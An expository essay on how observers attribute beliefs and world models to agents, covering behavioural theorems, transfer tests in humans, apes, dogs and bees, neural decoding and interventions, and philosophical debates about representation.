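In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved a similar theorem about agents that adapt to changes in their environment instead of to new goals. An agent that keeps performing well under a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which is a model of which things in the environment affect which others. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains the intuition. To control an outcome when something disturbs its direct causes, the agent must know how those causes affect the outcome. The disturbance may come through the causes of those causes, so the agent must know about these earlier causes too. The same reasoning applies to everything that influences the outcome.

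Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a green light is on whenever the latch on the robot's door is free. Either might control the other. If nobody alters the door, the robot can pursue any goal by knowing that the two go together and how its own actions affect them. If someone removes the bulb, the robot needs to know which controls the other to predict whether the latch will still open. An observer who only sets new goals in an unchanged building can't tell from the robot's choices whether it knows this.

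### True environments and false beliefs

The original theorem can't be used to identify false beliefs, because it assumes a competent agent, and that competence keeps the estimate close to the real environment's probabilities. Suppose the robot believes that the door opens 60% of the time when the true figure is 30%. It will turn right for every k up to 59. At k = 50 this is a bad mistake, since it will almost never get through more than 50 times in 100. The robot's failure rate is close to 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. An observer who applied the procedure anyway would get 0.6, which is the probability the robot believes, not the true one.

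Richens and colleagues describe a variant that allows this second reading. It defines competence using the chances of success according to the agent's own model, instead of the true chances. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. They point out that this requires less than Savage's theorem, since the observer needs to know only which action the agent chooses, and the agent may make some mistakes. However, the variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, so it can't be evidence that the agent has one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make a similar assumption when they derive limits on how well an observer can predict what an agent will do in new environments.

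To recover the robot's beliefs, the observer must also know that it is pursuing the stated goal. A simple bias makes little difference. If the robot valued success after a left turn twice as much as success after a right turn, it would switch at k = 28 instead of 30. But suppose instead that it liked getting through the door as well as achieving the goal, and valued a successful result 7/3 times as much for each extra time it got through. It would then switch at k = 50, like a robot that cared only about the stated goal and believed that p was 0.5. Different values can therefore produce the same behaviour as different beliefs, which is also what prevented an observer from measuring beliefs with bets. The original theorem avoids this problem by requiring the robot to do well at the stated goal, which this robot doesn't.

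The observer can check the robot's competence by letting it carry out the goals and recording how often it succeeds. But an observer who watches the robot push the door 100 times can also count how often the door opens. The procedure is therefore more useful for showing what a competent agent must know than for finding out about the door.

### Information about a model

When Richens and colleagues say that general agents contain world models, they mean that the agent's policy determines the transition probabilities to within a known error. Agents that work differently inside can fit this definition. For example, one delivery robot stores 0.3 as its estimate of p and calculates which alternative is more likely. Another has a list with "right" for every k from 0 to 29 and "left" for k from 30 to 100. They make the same choices, so the observer recovers 0.30 from both, although the second robot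 stores no estimate of p and calculates nothing.

Richens and colleagues also argue that any capable agent's internal activity must encode a world model, because that activity produces the policy. This is correct if "encode" means that someone with full details of the activity could work out the model. It doesn't follow that any single part of the agent carries the model, or that the agent uses it to predict anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Harwood and colleagues also don't say what form an internal model would take.

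Part of the difficulty is that "world model" has several meanings. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use the term for everything from learned simulators to systems that predict video, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. Both robots have a world model in that broad sense, but only the first has one if a world model must be something the agent consults to make predictions.

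### Which agents can be asked

Most agents an observer might want to study don't accept goals of this kind. The click robot always follows the same rule. A thermostat with a dial accepts many target temperatures, but it can't choose between "at most 30 of the next 100" and "more than 30". An animal would need training before it could respond to such a choice, and if the training let it practise on the door, the observer would be measuring what it learned in training instead of what it knew before.

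The most suitable subjects are artificial agents that follow instructions. Richens and colleagues mention several recent agents that can attempt new goals without further training. The goals are expressed in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, which their theorem also uses. They suggest using the procedure to find faults in such agents, but have so far tried it only on the small simulated agents.

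## Testing an attribution in new situations and against the internals

An observer who has fitted beliefs to recorded behaviour knows only that the attribution works for those recordings, and this may be for the wrong reason. The robot with a leaky memory and the robot that expected its source to swap sides behaved almost identically while the evidence was balanced, and differed clearly only when a long run of clicks came from one side. An observer can look for such situations deliberately by changing one part of the task and predicting what an agent with the attributed belief would do. If the observer can open the agent, they can also check whether anything inside behaves like the attributed belief.

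### Changing one component

Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, describe decisions in terms of a prior, a likelihood and a gain, which replaces the loss function in Acerbi and colleagues' model. An experimenter can change one of the three without changing the others. Suppose a person earns one point each time they correctly report whether a faint signal is present. If the experimenter reduces the reward for a correct "present" to half a point, the prior and the likelihood stay the same, but the person should now answer "present" only when the signal is more than twice as likely to be present as absent.

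The same idea works for a more elaborate click robot. In a quiet room, nine in ten clicks come from the source's side, and in an echoing hall, three in four clicks do. A white lamp means the source is equally likely to be on either side, and a red lamp means it is on the left five times in six. The robot trains with both lamps in the quiet room but only with the white lamp in the hall. In all three training situations, it does best to turn right as soon as right clicks outnumber left clicks by one.

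The experimenter then lights the red lamp in the hall for the first time. The odds that the source is on the right start at 1/5, and one right click raises them only to 3/5, so the robot should keep turning left until right clicks lead by two. A robot that had learned separately what the lamps mean and how reliable the clicks are would do this on its first trial. A robot that had learned one response for each pairing of room and lamp would have to learn a new one from feedback, or else rely on a lead of one click, which had worked everywhere else.

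*Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (Maloney and Mamassian, 2009) proposed tests of this kind, called transfer criteria. It argues that near-ideal performance is necessary for Bayesian inference but only weak evidence of it, and gives the example of a process that combines perceptual cues almost perfectly but hardly resembles Bayesian inference. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) explains that a learner that builds up a table of responses through reward will eventually seem to weigh its prior against its evidence correctly without having learned either probability distribution. Only the first trials with a new pairing of prior and evidence, before feedback can fill in the table, distinguish this learner from one that has learned the distributions.

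The criterion therefore depends on the agent's history as well as its behaviour. If the builder had already added an entry for the red lamp in the hall to the robot's table, the robot's first trial would look just like inference. The experimenter has to know that the agent had no earlier chance to acquire the new response.

Even after transfer tests, some different combinations of belief and value can still explain the same behaviour. For example, the tests cannot separate the betting robot's prior odds from its preference for charge on one side unless the observer assumes that training taught the robot the true odds.

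### How much people transfer

Kiryakova and colleagues asked people to find a hidden octopus on a screen. Eight dots, scattered around its true position, served as noisy evidence. The octopus was either black or white, and each colour had its own favourite area, which people could learn because the true position appeared after every guess. An ideal reasoner would guess a point between the centre of the dots and the centre of the favourite area, giving the dots a weight of

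w = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ_d²/8),

where σₚ is the spread of the octopus's positions and σ_d is the spread of the dots. For the octopus that moved around more, σₚ was 2.5% of the screen's width. The ideal weight is then 0.99 for tightly packed dots (σ_d = 0.6%), 0.85 for a medium spread (3%) and 0.58 for a wide one (6%).

In Kiryakova and colleagues' first experiment, 26 people practised for 900 trials with tight and medium dots before the widely spread dots appeared. They did not give the new dots significantly less weight than the medium ones (p = 0.103). But if they had been gradually filling in a table, the weight should have fallen with practice, and it did not. In a second experiment, 12 people were also told that one octopus tended to stay in a particular area while the other moved quite a bit. This group did give the new dots less weight (p = 0.034), although still far more than the ideal.

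These results are hard to interpret because people relied too heavily on the dots even in the situations they had practised. Someone who overestimates how reliable the dots are will change their weighting only slightly when the dots spread out, even if they reason perfectly from that false belief. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, dealt with this by first estimating each person's own prior and likelihood from their behaviour. They then calculated

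transfer score = measured change in weight / change predicted from that person's own estimates.

A score of 1 means the person adjusted as much as Bayes' rule requires given what they seemed to believe, and a score of 0 means they did not adjust. If the estimates predicted that the weight would fall from 0.9 to 0.7 and it fell only to 0.8, the score would be 0.5.

In one task, someone throws a coin into a pond, five dots mark the splashes, and the participant places a net where the coin might be. Throwers differ in accuracy, which supplies the prior. Participants practised with, for example, an accurate thrower and tight splashes, and an inaccurate thrower and scattered splashes. They were then tested on the inaccurate thrower with tight splashes, without seeing where the coin had landed. Among 96 people, the average score was 0.59 for those who had learned about the throwers one at a time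 and 0.46 for those who had learned about both together, a difference that could easily be chance. A repeat with 159 people gave medians of 0.52 and 0.50. People did no better in their last ten trials of the new pairing than in their first ten, so they were probably not learning the answer during the test.

A second experiment used one thrower and a spread of splashes that participants had never seen. The median score was 0.85 (0.84 in the repeat) when the new spread lay between two familiar ones, and 0.35 (0.40 in the repeat) when it was wider than any they had seen. The difference between the groups was statistically clear only in the larger repeat. Individual scores varied widely, and Lin and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable when people rely almost entirely on the dots, as many did here.

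An observer who had watched only the practice trials and attributed Bayesian beliefs would have predicted the direction of these adjustments but often overestimated their size. A table with no entry for the new pairing would have predicted no adjustment. Lin and colleagues also tested a learned straight-line rule and a memory for past examples, and neither fitted as well as a Bayesian model. They suggest that people learn an approximation to Bayesian inference that works well within the range of their experience but poorly outside it. A belief that an observer estimates in one range of situations may therefore predict behaviour poorly in another.

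### Povinelli's problem

Animals are harder to test because an experimenter cannot explain the task to them or ask what they understood. In the most disputed cases, a researcher claims that an animal believes something about what another individual sees or believes.

Suppose a chimpanzee leaves a piece of food alone when a rival is facing it. A researcher might say that the chimpanzee thinks the rival can see the food. But the chimpanzee cannot perceive the rival's seeing, and has to infer it from cues such as open eyes and the direction of the body. Its reasoning would run

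cues → the rival sees the food → the rival will try to take it.

A chimpanzee that went directly from the cues to the last step would make the same prediction. If the researcher varies the cues, the shorter rule can include the new cues too. This difficulty is often called Povinelli's problem, after the comparative psychologist Daniel Povinelli. It resembles the case of the two delivery robots, one that calculated its choices from an estimate and one that looked them up in a list.

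Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, give an evolutionary reason to take the shorter rule seriously. They suggest that humans and chimpanzees inherited the same ability to form "behavioral abstractions", or general categories of behaviour, and that only the human lineage may have added a system for thinking about minds. If so, people would automatically interpret a chimpanzee's behaviour as evidence of mindreading even if the chimpanzee was using only the older ability. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, concludes that researchers in the field are stuck in intractable conceptual problems that they mostly fail to acknowledge.

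### The goggles test

In 1998 Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment to separate the two explanations. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that differ in colour, and finds that it can see through one but not the other. It then meets someone wearing one of the pairs. Nothing about the wearer's eyes or posture shows whether they can see, so an animal that responds correctly must be using what it learned from its own experience. This transfer test changes only what the animal knows about the barrier.

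Young children passed a version of the test by following an adult's gaze more often through a blindfold they knew was see-through. Chimpanzees gave mixed results. Whether a mask was see-through made no difference to how they followed gaze or begged for food, but when stealing food from a competitor, they preferred the piece behind a screen they had found to be opaque.

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) combined the test with a false-belief task. They randomly assigned each of 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans) to one of two white cloth barriers that looked the same from a distance. For about five minutes, an experimenter showed each ape food and other objects beside the barrier and then behind it. Up close, one group could see the objects through the cloth and the other could not.

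The next day, after a short reminder, both groups watched the same video. A person in an ape costume hides an object in one of two boxes while a man watches. While the man is behind the barrier, the costumed character moves the object to the second box, then takes it out and leaves with it. When the man returns, he reaches towards a point midway between the boxes for six seconds. The apes should expect him to search the first box if they think he could not see through the barrier, but they have no reason to expect him to search either box if they think he saw everything.

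Kano and colleagues measured how long each ape looked at the two boxes during the reach, using

(time on first box − time on second box) / (time on both).

The 13 apes in the opaque group that looked at either box favoured the first one (P = 0.019). The 17 in the see-through group did not favour either (P = 0.42), and the two groups differed significantly (P = 0.033). The groups did not differ significantly in which box the apes looked at first (P = 0.46).

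This is modest evidence. It comes from one of two measures, and 17 of the 47 apes contributed no data because they looked at neither box. The researchers also planned to use a black barrier but abandoned it after it frightened one chimpanzee and its see-through version was harder to see through. In support of the result, Kano and colleagues found that both groups paid equal attention to the object's movements, and that the opaque group behaved like apes in an earlier study where the man had left the room.

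Even if the effect is real, sceptics can reply that the apes might have learned that one cloth blocks a line of sight and the other does not, and then applied the rule that people search for an object where they last had a clear line of sight to it. This rule concerns only geometry and requires no idea of what the man experiences. Kano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but answer that the original rule, that people search where they last saw something, cannot easily explain why identical videos produced different expectations. An ape must at least have learned how a barrier affects its own sight and applied this to someone else.

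Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill describe an alternative between the two positions, a minimal kind of mindreading that records where someone last encountered an object but does not represent full beliefs. It would be enough to pass this test. It should fail when someone is wrong about what an object is rather than where it is, so Kano and colleagues recommend testing apes on mistakes of that kind.

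Dogs can learn which barrier is see-through and still fail tests of whether they apply that knowledge to what a person can see. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) tested 92 pet dogs with two tunnels of different colours, one with a transparent screen inside and the other with an opaque one. When an experimenter sat out of sight behind the tunnels and made chopping noises, 23 of 32 dogs went first to the tunnel they could see through, so most remembered which it was. But they were no more likely to follow the experimenter's gaze when she looked through the transparent screen than when she looked towards the opaque one. In a separate task, they did not prefer to steal food that the opaque screen hid from her.

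Dogs respond to whether people's eyes are open and whether ordinary barriers block their view, so an observer might have concluded that dogs understand seeing. That attribution failed when the familiar cues were absent. The failure may still depend on the task, since chimpanzees also failed the gaze-following version but passed the one about stealing. Heyes (2015) recommends using the goggles method with inanimate objects in place of people, and also on species unlikely to be capable of mindreading. If those controls produced the same results, mindreading would be a poor explanation.

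### Do honeybees have maps?

Researchers have had a similar dispute about what honeybees know of the land around their hive. Some attribute a cognitive map to them, meaning a single memory of where places lie relative to each other. Others say a bee can get home using separate memories, such as what certain places look like and which way to fly from each.

The usual test is to move a bee to a place from which it has never made the journey. A displaced bee often begins by flying in the direction it would have taken from its original position. When this does not lead to its goal, it turns and flies more or less directly home. A bee with a map could do this, but so could one that recognised a landmark and remembered the direction home from there relative to the sun.

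In 2014 James Cheeseman, Randolf Menzel and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation. They anaesthetised bees, which shifted their internal clocks and so their sense of direction from the sun. If the bees relied on remembered sun directions, they should have flown home at the wrong angle. The anaesthetised bees got home as quickly and accurately as other bees, which the researchers took as evidence for a map. Allen Cheung and other critics replied that this conclusion assumes the landscape gives a bee enough information to recognise where it is but not enough to guide it home. If bees can steer by the view, they could have got home without using the sun or a map.

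A 2023 study by Zhengwei Wang, Menzel and colleagues used places that the bees had learned about from other bees but not visited. A returning forager performs a waggle dance, which indicates the direction and distance of food from the hive. The researchers caught bees leaving the hive after following a dance, released them at distant sites and tracked them by radar. If the dance gives only a flying instruction, the bees should fly the indicated distance in the indicated direction and search there, far from the food. The bees first flew this way, but their searches were then biased towards the food's true location.

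The bees had never made the journey to the food, so remembered views of it cannot explain this bias. The result favours a map more strongly than the earlier homing experiments do, but it is weaker evidence than a direct flight to the food would have been. The argument also depends on ruling out features of the landscape that might attract any searching bee. These experiments tested the attribution from behaviour alone.

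### Reading a state and changing it

When researchers can record an agent's internal states, they often train a decoder, a program that estimates some variable from those states. Successful decoding shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. For example, a decoder could work out the room's temperature to the degree from the thermostat's count of steps since it last switched, although changing the count would not affect the heater.

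To find out whether a state affects behaviour, the researcher has to change it. Writing 3 into the click robot's counter should make the robot turn right and keep turning right until three left clicks have arrived. That would confirm that the counter plays the role the observer had attributed to the belief. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (Hayes, 2026) applies both steps to simulated foragers. Their early internal activity predicted later success with a score of about 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because this did not show that the activity caused the success, Hayes also disturbed parts of the agents and found that their behaviour or the predictive information changed. Hayes describes the internal states as only partly causally involved.

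### Beer's evolved agents

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer studied a simulated agent whose mechanism he had complete access to. The agent moves left and right while a circle or a diamond falls towards it. It has seven distance sensors and a small neural network, which Beer produced by artificial evolution. The agent first moves back and forth beneath the object, as if to inspect it, then catches circles and avoids diamonds.

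Beer switched the object's shape partway through its fall to look for the point at which the agent decided what the object was. The agent responded to the new shape if the switch came early and to the old one if it came late. It appeared to commit itself gradually, with no single moment of decision, whereas an observer might say that it gathers evidence, decides what the object is and then acts on that decision.

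Beer then analysed the equations for the network, the body and the object together. He found that catching and avoiding arose from the continuing interaction of all three and could not be assigned to the network alone. This analysis of the internals supported the claim that the agent distinguishes the shapes, but not the claim that it first settles on an internal label and then acts on it. The switches intervened on the object rather than the network, and the conclusions about the network came from its equations. These are stronger evidence than a correlation because in a simulation they fully describe the mechanism.

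### A network that learned to navigate

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) studies a network that navigates mazes on a 10-by-10 grid. The network sees only the nine squares centred on its position. Each time it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its internal state, so it can use what it has learned on the next attempt. In 10,000 mazes it had never seen, it reached the goal 96% of the time, and its paths became shorter with repeated attempts.

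An observer would probably conclude that the agent remembers the layout. Li and Liu accept that the behaviour alone does not establish this, and they examined the network's 128 internal values. They turned each path into a small greyscale image and compared the images with the internal values using canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted combinations of each set that correlate as strongly as possible. The first ten pairs of combinations all had correlations above 0.8. In the main text they report correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 for untrained or reduced networks, but they describe one random network as having strong correlations in the first few pairs.

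A correspondence between the network's internal states and the agent's own paths is weaker evidence of a map than it seems. Those states produce the movements that make up the paths, so we should expect some correspondence even if the network does not represent the layout.

The interventions are more useful. Normally the network took about 250 steps to settle on a successful route. When Li and Liu gave it the internal state that went with the best path, it took about 50. It still took about 50 when they kept only the highly correlated part of that state and randomised the rest. When they randomised the highly correlated part instead, it took about 250 again.

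So that part of the state contains information that the network can use to find a route. The evidence that it is necessary for ordinary navigation is weaker. Li and Liu state in their introduction that disturbing it doubles path length and halves the success rate, but in the step counts, randomising it only removed the advantage they had added. The experiment also does not show whether the network has a map or only a memory of one good route, a question researchers also dispute about bees. Blocking the route just after supplying the internal state would help, because a network with a map should find a detour faster than one that had stored only the path.

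### Looking for inferred beliefs in neural activity

Researchers can also compare the beliefs they infer by inverse rational control with neural activity recorded during the behaviour. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* did this for simulated foragers. It tested whether the inferred beliefs could be decoded from the forager's network activity, whether the decoded beliefs changed from one moment to the next as the inferred model predicted, and whether they predicted the forager's actions. The activity agreed with the attribution in all three tests, though each test was correlational. The second test is stricter than ordinary decoding, because a signal could match a belief on average and still change in the wrong way when new evidence arrived.

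Evidence from real brains is less direct. In *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex* (2023), Kaushik Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues recorded neural activity in monkeys doing a version of the firefly task. They could use the combined activity of many neurons to decode the monkey's displacement from the target. The decoded estimates also predicted how well the monkey navigated on individual trials, as they should if the neurons carried the monkey's own estimate, including its errors. Successful decoding alone would not be evidence of a belief, because the decoder might be tracking the monkey's true position.

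The researchers also changed how the world in the task responded to the monkey. The neural representation of the hidden displacement changed, while the representations of what the monkey saw and how it moved stayed stable. This fits the idea that the representation of displacement depends on the monkey's model of the task. But the researchers did not alter that representation directly to see whether the monkey would then stop somewhere else.

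## Whether attributed beliefs are internal representations

Suppose an observer attributes beliefs to an agent and repeatedly uses them to predict correctly what the agent does in situations it has never faced. People who accept this evidence still disagree about what it shows. Some regard the beliefs as part of the observer's description. Others regard them as facts about the agent, either because the description fits so well or because some structure inside the agent represents what it believes. The click-counting robot and the list-storing robot are good test cases because they behave identically but work differently.

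### Beliefs as the observer's choice

Virgo and colleagues argue that the patterns in a system's dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system, but that the observer chooses between the possible interpretations. Asking which interpretation is correct makes sense only as a question about something outside the system, and they suggest looking at what a device's designer intended or what evolution selected for. If an engineer built the click robot to find loudspeakers, that is a reason to read a count of 2 as evidence about a loudspeaker and not as two people in a room, even though the robot itself would be the same if the engineer had built it to count people.

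The best argument for this view is that two observers who know every state of the robot and every rule it follows can still disagree. One can read a count of 1 as 60% confidence while the other reads it as 75%.

John McCarthy had defended a similar view decades earlier in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His simplest example is a thermostat, to which he ascribes only the beliefs that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. The philosopher John Searle described this as Searle's own favourite exaggerated claim about computers (reprinted in Futility Closet, *Hot Air*, 2024).

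McCarthy once ascribed beliefs to thermostats to find a fault in his own heating, though he admits that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat. The upstairs of his house was too hot, and he wondered whether a thermostat there "believed" it was too cold or the furnace's thermostat was wrong about the water. Neither was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. He also points out that thermostats measure temperature in many ways, so we can ascribe the same beliefs to thermostats with different mechanisms.

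McCarthy limits which beliefs an observer may ascribe to a machine. A good ascription should give the machine fairly consistent beliefs that change sensibly with new observations, and should explain its actions as attempts to reach its goals. It should also include no more beliefs than the explanation needs, which is why he ascribes none to stones. If several ascriptions are reasonably good, the machine believes only what is common to all of them.

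The observers who disagreed about whether the click robot wants to face the source or avoid it also disagree about what it believes when its count is 1. One says it is 75% confident that the source is on the right, and the other says 25%. But both say it is 62.5% confident that the next click will come from the right. If these are the only good ascriptions, this rule implies that the robot believes the next click will probably come from the right and has no belief about where the source is.

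McCarthy expects such conflicts to be rare for machines of practical interest. He compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, where two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. The click robot's behaviour could be like a very short message. However, the exchange between probability and value that affected the betting robot also affects complicated agents, so observing more behaviour does not always help. McCarthy might reply that the question has no precise answer. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he argues that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that demanding a definition for every possible situation unfairly destroys them.

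A deeper objection is that an observer must have beliefs to attribute any. If every belief exists only relative to an observer, the observer's beliefs require a further observer, and so on without end. As-if theorists avoid this regress by leaving open whether people, or any other agents, have beliefs in some fuller sense.

### Rocks, walls and consistency

If the observer chooses the interpretation, something has to stop the observer from attributing beliefs to everything. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that a rock carries out the steps of any simple machine that runs without inputs. Suppose the machine alternates between states A and B for seven minutes. The rock's physical state is slightly different in each minute, so one can define "A" as whatever state it is in during the odd minutes and "B" as whatever state it is in during the even ones. Searle argued similarly in 1990 that the wall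 behind him has so many moving molecules that some pattern of their movements must match the structure of the word processor WordStar.

The same trick works for beliefs if the observer has to explain only one run. Suppose the click robot receives two right clicks and then a left click while a rock cools beside it. With p = 0.75, the confidence in "right" that the observer attributes to the robot goes from 50% to 75%, then to 90%, and back to 75%. The rock passes through four states in the same period, and the observer can assign the four percentages to those states in order.

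The consistency equation rules out this reading because it also covers clicks that could have arrived but did not. If the second click had come from the left, the rock would still have cooled into its third state, which already stands for 90%, but Bayes' rule requires 50%. In general, if a system's next state does not depend on its input, a consistent interpretation must assign the same belief after every input that the attributed model allows. A rock that does not respond to clicks therefore cannot be consistently interpreted as learning from them.

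But the equation doesn't exclude beliefs that change without learning. The observer can attribute to the rock the belief that the world follows a fixed script ("right, right, left") and interpret each of the rock's states as certainty about the current position in that script. Any click that departs from the script then counts as subjectively impossible, so the equation doesn't limit what follows it.

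The equation is also too permissive about systems that keep a trace of everything that happens to them. David Chalmers made a related point in his reply to Putnam, that a system that records all its inputs can satisfy even conditions about inputs it never received. Suppose each series of clicks left the molecules of Searle's wall in a different arrangement. An observer could assign to each arrangement the belief that Bayes' rule gives for that series, and the interpretation would be consistent whatever clicks arrived. The equation allows this in principle, though random disturbances would prevent it in a real wall, because they could take the wall from any state to any other, and only trivial interpretations fit a machine that can do that.

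### Real patterns

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a way to separate a useful attribution from an arbitrary one. A pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. One example is a grid of 900 dots printed as alternating black and white squares, with some dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are flipped, one can describe the squares and give the positions of the nine exceptions, at about 10 bits each. If half the dots are flipped, no description is shorter than the full list, and the pattern is gone.

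Dennett argues that beliefs are real patterns because attributing them lets people predict behaviour without tracking every physical detail. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. Someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer who recognised it as a chess computer could predict its next move by working out a good move, instead of calculating the state of every cell.

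The click robot's behaviour is so strongly patterned that one sentence can replace a table of about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries listing its turn after every series of up to 100 clicks. But that sentence need not mention beliefs. "It turns right after more right clicks than left" is as short as "it turns to the side where the source probably is", and more exact. Attributing beliefs would start to shorten the description if the robot also took account of rooms, lamps and stakes, because a single attribution could then replace a separate rule for each combination.

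Two observers may also find different patterns in the same data, perhaps a simple one with many exceptions and a complicated one with few. Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about which observer is right. Many philosophers have wondered whether this counts as realism about beliefs. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) tries to strengthen his view by appealing to how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern robustly, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation.

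This stricter test rules out beliefs in the wall, because to read them from its molecules, a program would have to reconstruct every click from an immense number of tiny movements. For the list-storing robot, the program would only have to subtract left clicks from right clicks, so the test does not rule out beliefs there.

### The best overall interpretation

Interpretationists hold that beliefs are what a good interpreter would attribute, and that the best interpretation settles what someone believes. Donald Davidson argued that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about someone's beliefs. People find out what others believe from what they say and do, so he saw no reason to suppose that there are facts about belief that no interpreter could discover. The interpreter must also be charitable, assuming that the other person is mostly right and mostly rational.

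Davidson accepted that several interpretations may be equally good, and compared them to Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature. The comparison fits the observers who disagree about whether the robot wants to face or avoid the source, because they agree about the probability of every click. It does not fit observers who disagree about whether p is 0.6 or 0.75. When the count is 1, the first expects the robot to think a right click is 52% likely, and the second expects 62.5%. They disagree about how surprised the robot should be, and an observer cannot tell from its turns which is right.

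David Lewis gave the interpreter more evidence, namely all the physical facts about a person, including internal ones. The interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that best fit these facts. Lewis also preferred interpretations that use natural properties to those that use contrived ones. This preference would count against the testing-environment interpretation described earlier, in which the robot believes only that it must do exactly what it does or lose all chance of success. A sceptic can reply that the observer then needs to know which properties are natural, and the agent's behaviour doesn't show this.

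### Block's look-up table

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine intended to show that no interpretation based on behaviour alone could be enough. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and replies with the next line. Its replies are as good as a person's, but Block argued that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that the only intelligence involved is that of the programmers.

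A click robot could work the same way, looking up the correct turn for every possible series of clicks in a table without ever counting. If behaviour alone determined what an agent believes, this robot would have the same beliefs about the source as the counting robot. Anyone who finds that absurd has to accept that beliefs depend partly on how an agent produces its behaviour. Lewis can accept this because his interpreter also considers the internal facts. Dennett has more difficulty accepting it, because the compressible pattern in the turns is the same for both robots.

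The usual reply is that such machines are impossible in practice. A table for 100 clicks would weigh about 50 tonnes even if each entry were a single carbon atom, and one for 200 clicks would need more atoms than the Earth contains. Block answered that his claim is about what intelligence is, and a machine that is possible in principle is enough to refute a definition. The reply is more useful to someone observing a real robot. If the robot keeps turning correctly through long and varied series of clicks, it can't be looking up each series separately, so its mechanism must treat many histories alike.

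### What makes a structure a representation

Realists about vehicles hold that a belief requires a structure that represents something and that the agent itself uses. Their best argument is that these structures explain an agent's errors as well as its successes. If a knock adds 1 to the counting robot's total, the robot will keep acting as if right clicks were ahead by one more than they are. If a fault changes one recorded left click to a right click in the list-storing robot, the error is 2. If a fault changes one entry in the table robot, it makes a wrong turn after one exact series of clicks and is correct after all others. Because the three robots have the same policy, an observer needs to know about their internals to predict these differences.

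But a structure can matter to behaviour without representing anything. The philosopher William Ramsey argued in 2007 that anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain what it does *as a representation*. He gave the example of a gun's firing pin. Pulling the trigger reliably moves the pin, which fires the gun, yet nobody needs to say that the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey thought that many of the "detectors" described by neuroscientists are like this. He was more sympathetic to internal maps and models, where a system uses the structure's resemblance to what it stands for.

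The click robot's counter does a little more than a firing pin, because it keeps a running total after the clicks have stopped, and the robot relies on that total rising and falling with the lead of right clicks. So the counter is perhaps a very small model of that lead. It is harder to see it as a model of where the source is, because the robot would use the count in the same way if the clicks had no source.

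Scientists also use the word "representation" in several weaker senses. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) surveys how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word, and identifies three main standards. Under the least demanding standard, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The second also requires the information to be useful for the agent's goals or in a form the agent could use. The third requires the state to actually affect what the agent does. Baker, Lange and colleagues don't treat the stricter standards as more correct, since different standards suit different research projects.

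The list-storing robot's list carries information about the lead and about the order of the clicks. By the usual test, information is in a usable form if a linear decoder (one that only adds up weighted values) can extract it. The lead meets this test if the robot records right clicks as +1 and left clicks as −1, because the sum of the list is then the lead. The position of each click in the list is just as easy to read. But order never affects a turn, so the list represents it at the first two levels but not at the third.

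Behaviour can sometimes be evidence about what information an agent uses. Baker, Lange and colleagues describe experiments in which frogs attacked cardboard shapes that moved like worms. The frogs behaved as they do with real worms, which suggests that they hunt using only features that the cardboard and the worms share. This conclusion would not hold if frogs used a different mechanism in such unnatural conditions.

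The frog is also a problem for vehicle realists. Researchers have known for decades that part of its brain responds to small, dark moving spots and helps produce the attack, but they still disagree about whether that activity represents spots, prey or something else. Showing that an agent uses a structure therefore doesn't settle what the structure represents.

### Coupling without representation

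Anti-representationalists, such as Brooks, think the search for such a structure is often a mistake. In 1995 Tim van Gelder supported this view with the example of the governor James Watt used to control steam engines. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine again. A digital device could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating an adjustment, but Watt's governor has no such steps. At every moment the arm angle and the engine speed each affect how the other is changing. Van Gelder argued that this relationship is too close and too continuous to describe as one thing representing another.

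Inman Harvey objects for a different reason. He holds that a representation needs someone who uses it to stand for something to someone, so it is a mistake to speak of representations inside a brain or robot without saying who the users are. Some enactivists add that carrying information is not the same as having content that could be true or false. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin point out that the number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but the rings are not a true or false statement about that age.

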